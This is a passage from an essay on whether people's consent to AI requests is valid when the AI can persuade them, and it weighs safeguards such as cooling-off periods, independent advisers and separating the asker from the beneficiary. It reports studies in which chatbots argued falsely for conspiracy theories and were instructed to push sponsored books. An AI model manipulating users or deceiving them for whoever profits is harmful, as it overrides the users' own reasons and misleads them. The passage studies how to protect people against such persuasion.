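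However, the test would invalidate too much consent, because people are often close to undecided. If a friend could talk Hana into either of two restaurants, her agreement to go to the one he suggests is still valid. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure, so their results don't show that a model could have turned committed believers into sceptics and back. The readers who chose sponsored books may also have liked several books about equally.

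The test also has to hold the system's methods fixed. Suppose an assistant gave Hana accurate reasons for the backup and could have talked her out of it only by lying. Since it didn't lie, its ability to do so had no effect on her answer. When Costello and colleagues required accurate claims both for and against a theory, arguing against it lowered belief by 11 points, while arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6. An honest system is therefore more likely to pass, as it should be.

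Some invalid consent would also pass. A casino host who tempts a recovering gambler might be unable to persuade him to stay away from the tables, but the host still got the gambler's agreement by exploiting a weakness.

Nobody can run the test on one person, because she can't hear both pitches for the first time. A company could run it on groups. Suppose 90 percent of users agree when the assistant argues for backing up their photos, and 15 percent agree when it argues against. Then between 75 and 85 percent of users would have given whichever answer it argued for. If 80 percent agree even when it argues against, that share is only 10 to 20 percent. The company could try this with photo backups, but it would be wrong to collect data by talking patients out of operations they need.

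A better test would vary the person's reasons and keep the system's goal the same. The earlier test for indifference does this by comparing users whose phones are nearly full with users who have plenty of space. If both groups agree equally often, their need for a backup isn't what leads them to agree. The comparison doesn't penalise people for being undecided, and it measures whether their reasons affect their answers, which is what matters for control. It still gives only an average, so it can show that a company's way of asking is unacceptable but not which users validly agreed.

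### Safeguards that don't depend on training

A system's rewards are hard to get right, and outsiders can rarely inspect them. It is easier to check whether the system follows rules about how it asks for consent. A law could require cooling-off periods, independent advice, limits on speed and length, or a separation between the party that asks and the party that benefits.

*Cooling-off periods* give people time to change their minds. Consumers in the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but the effects of AI persuasion often last longer. The moral changes were still there after two weeks. In the *Science* project, 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect on political views remained after a month. Waiting for the effect to disappear could take many months, which is impractical for most permissions. Waiting a night or a week would work better against influence that depends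 on a passing mood, such as a compliment after a bad day. It would also give people time to ask someone else.

Most people make little use of a right to cancel. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by only about 5 points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books. A stronger rule would let the permission lapse unless the person confirmed it after the wait. The system should not act until the wait is over. It would also have to stay silent on the subject during that time because, as *Risks from AI persuasion* points out, a persuader doesn't need a permanent effect if people come back before it wears off.

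*Independent advice* has better evidence. After the model argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues had it tell participants that it had misled them and correct its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the model could identify exactly which claims were false, and participants knew they had been deceived. An independent adviser would at least need to see the earlier conversation.

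The fall below the starting point is also a reason for caution, because an AI adviser is a persuader too, and the person may end up agreeing with whichever system spoke last. The adviser should therefore point out what the first system got wrong or left out, and leave the recommendation to someone the person chooses.

*Limits on speed and length* reduced the AI's effect on attitudes by 4.2 points, or roughly 30 percent. The slower AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters were on average. Packing a conversation with facts did least to increase petition signing, so such limits may do less to prevent a hasty yes than to prevent a change of opinion. They could harm a patient who had to wait 90 seconds for each short answer about her operation. It would be more sensible to limit what a system says in favour of its own request and let it answer questions in full.

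*Separating the asker from the beneficiary* directly addresses the incentive to persuade. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent of people chose one, not significantly more than with the search page. The large increase came from instructing it to sell. A shop could still let a chatbot describe its books, provided that whoever wrote its instructions didn't profit from particular titles. Similarly, a hospital could let a robot's manufacturer supply information about the robot, but have a nurse with nothing to gain ask for the patient's decision.

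Having someone other than the beneficiary ask for consent doesn't work if that person depends on the beneficiary for money, or if the persuasion has already happened. A neutral nurse can't help much if the patient has spent a month talking to the manufacturer's chatbot. The nurse would have to know about those conversations and be free to send the patient to an independent adviser before accepting the patient's consent.

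People can also learn to resist an AI's persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 274 participants a short tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels. The tutorial cut the chatbot's odds of success by 42 percent, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent. Fan and colleagues measured this straight after the tutorial, so it isn't clear how long the protection lasts.
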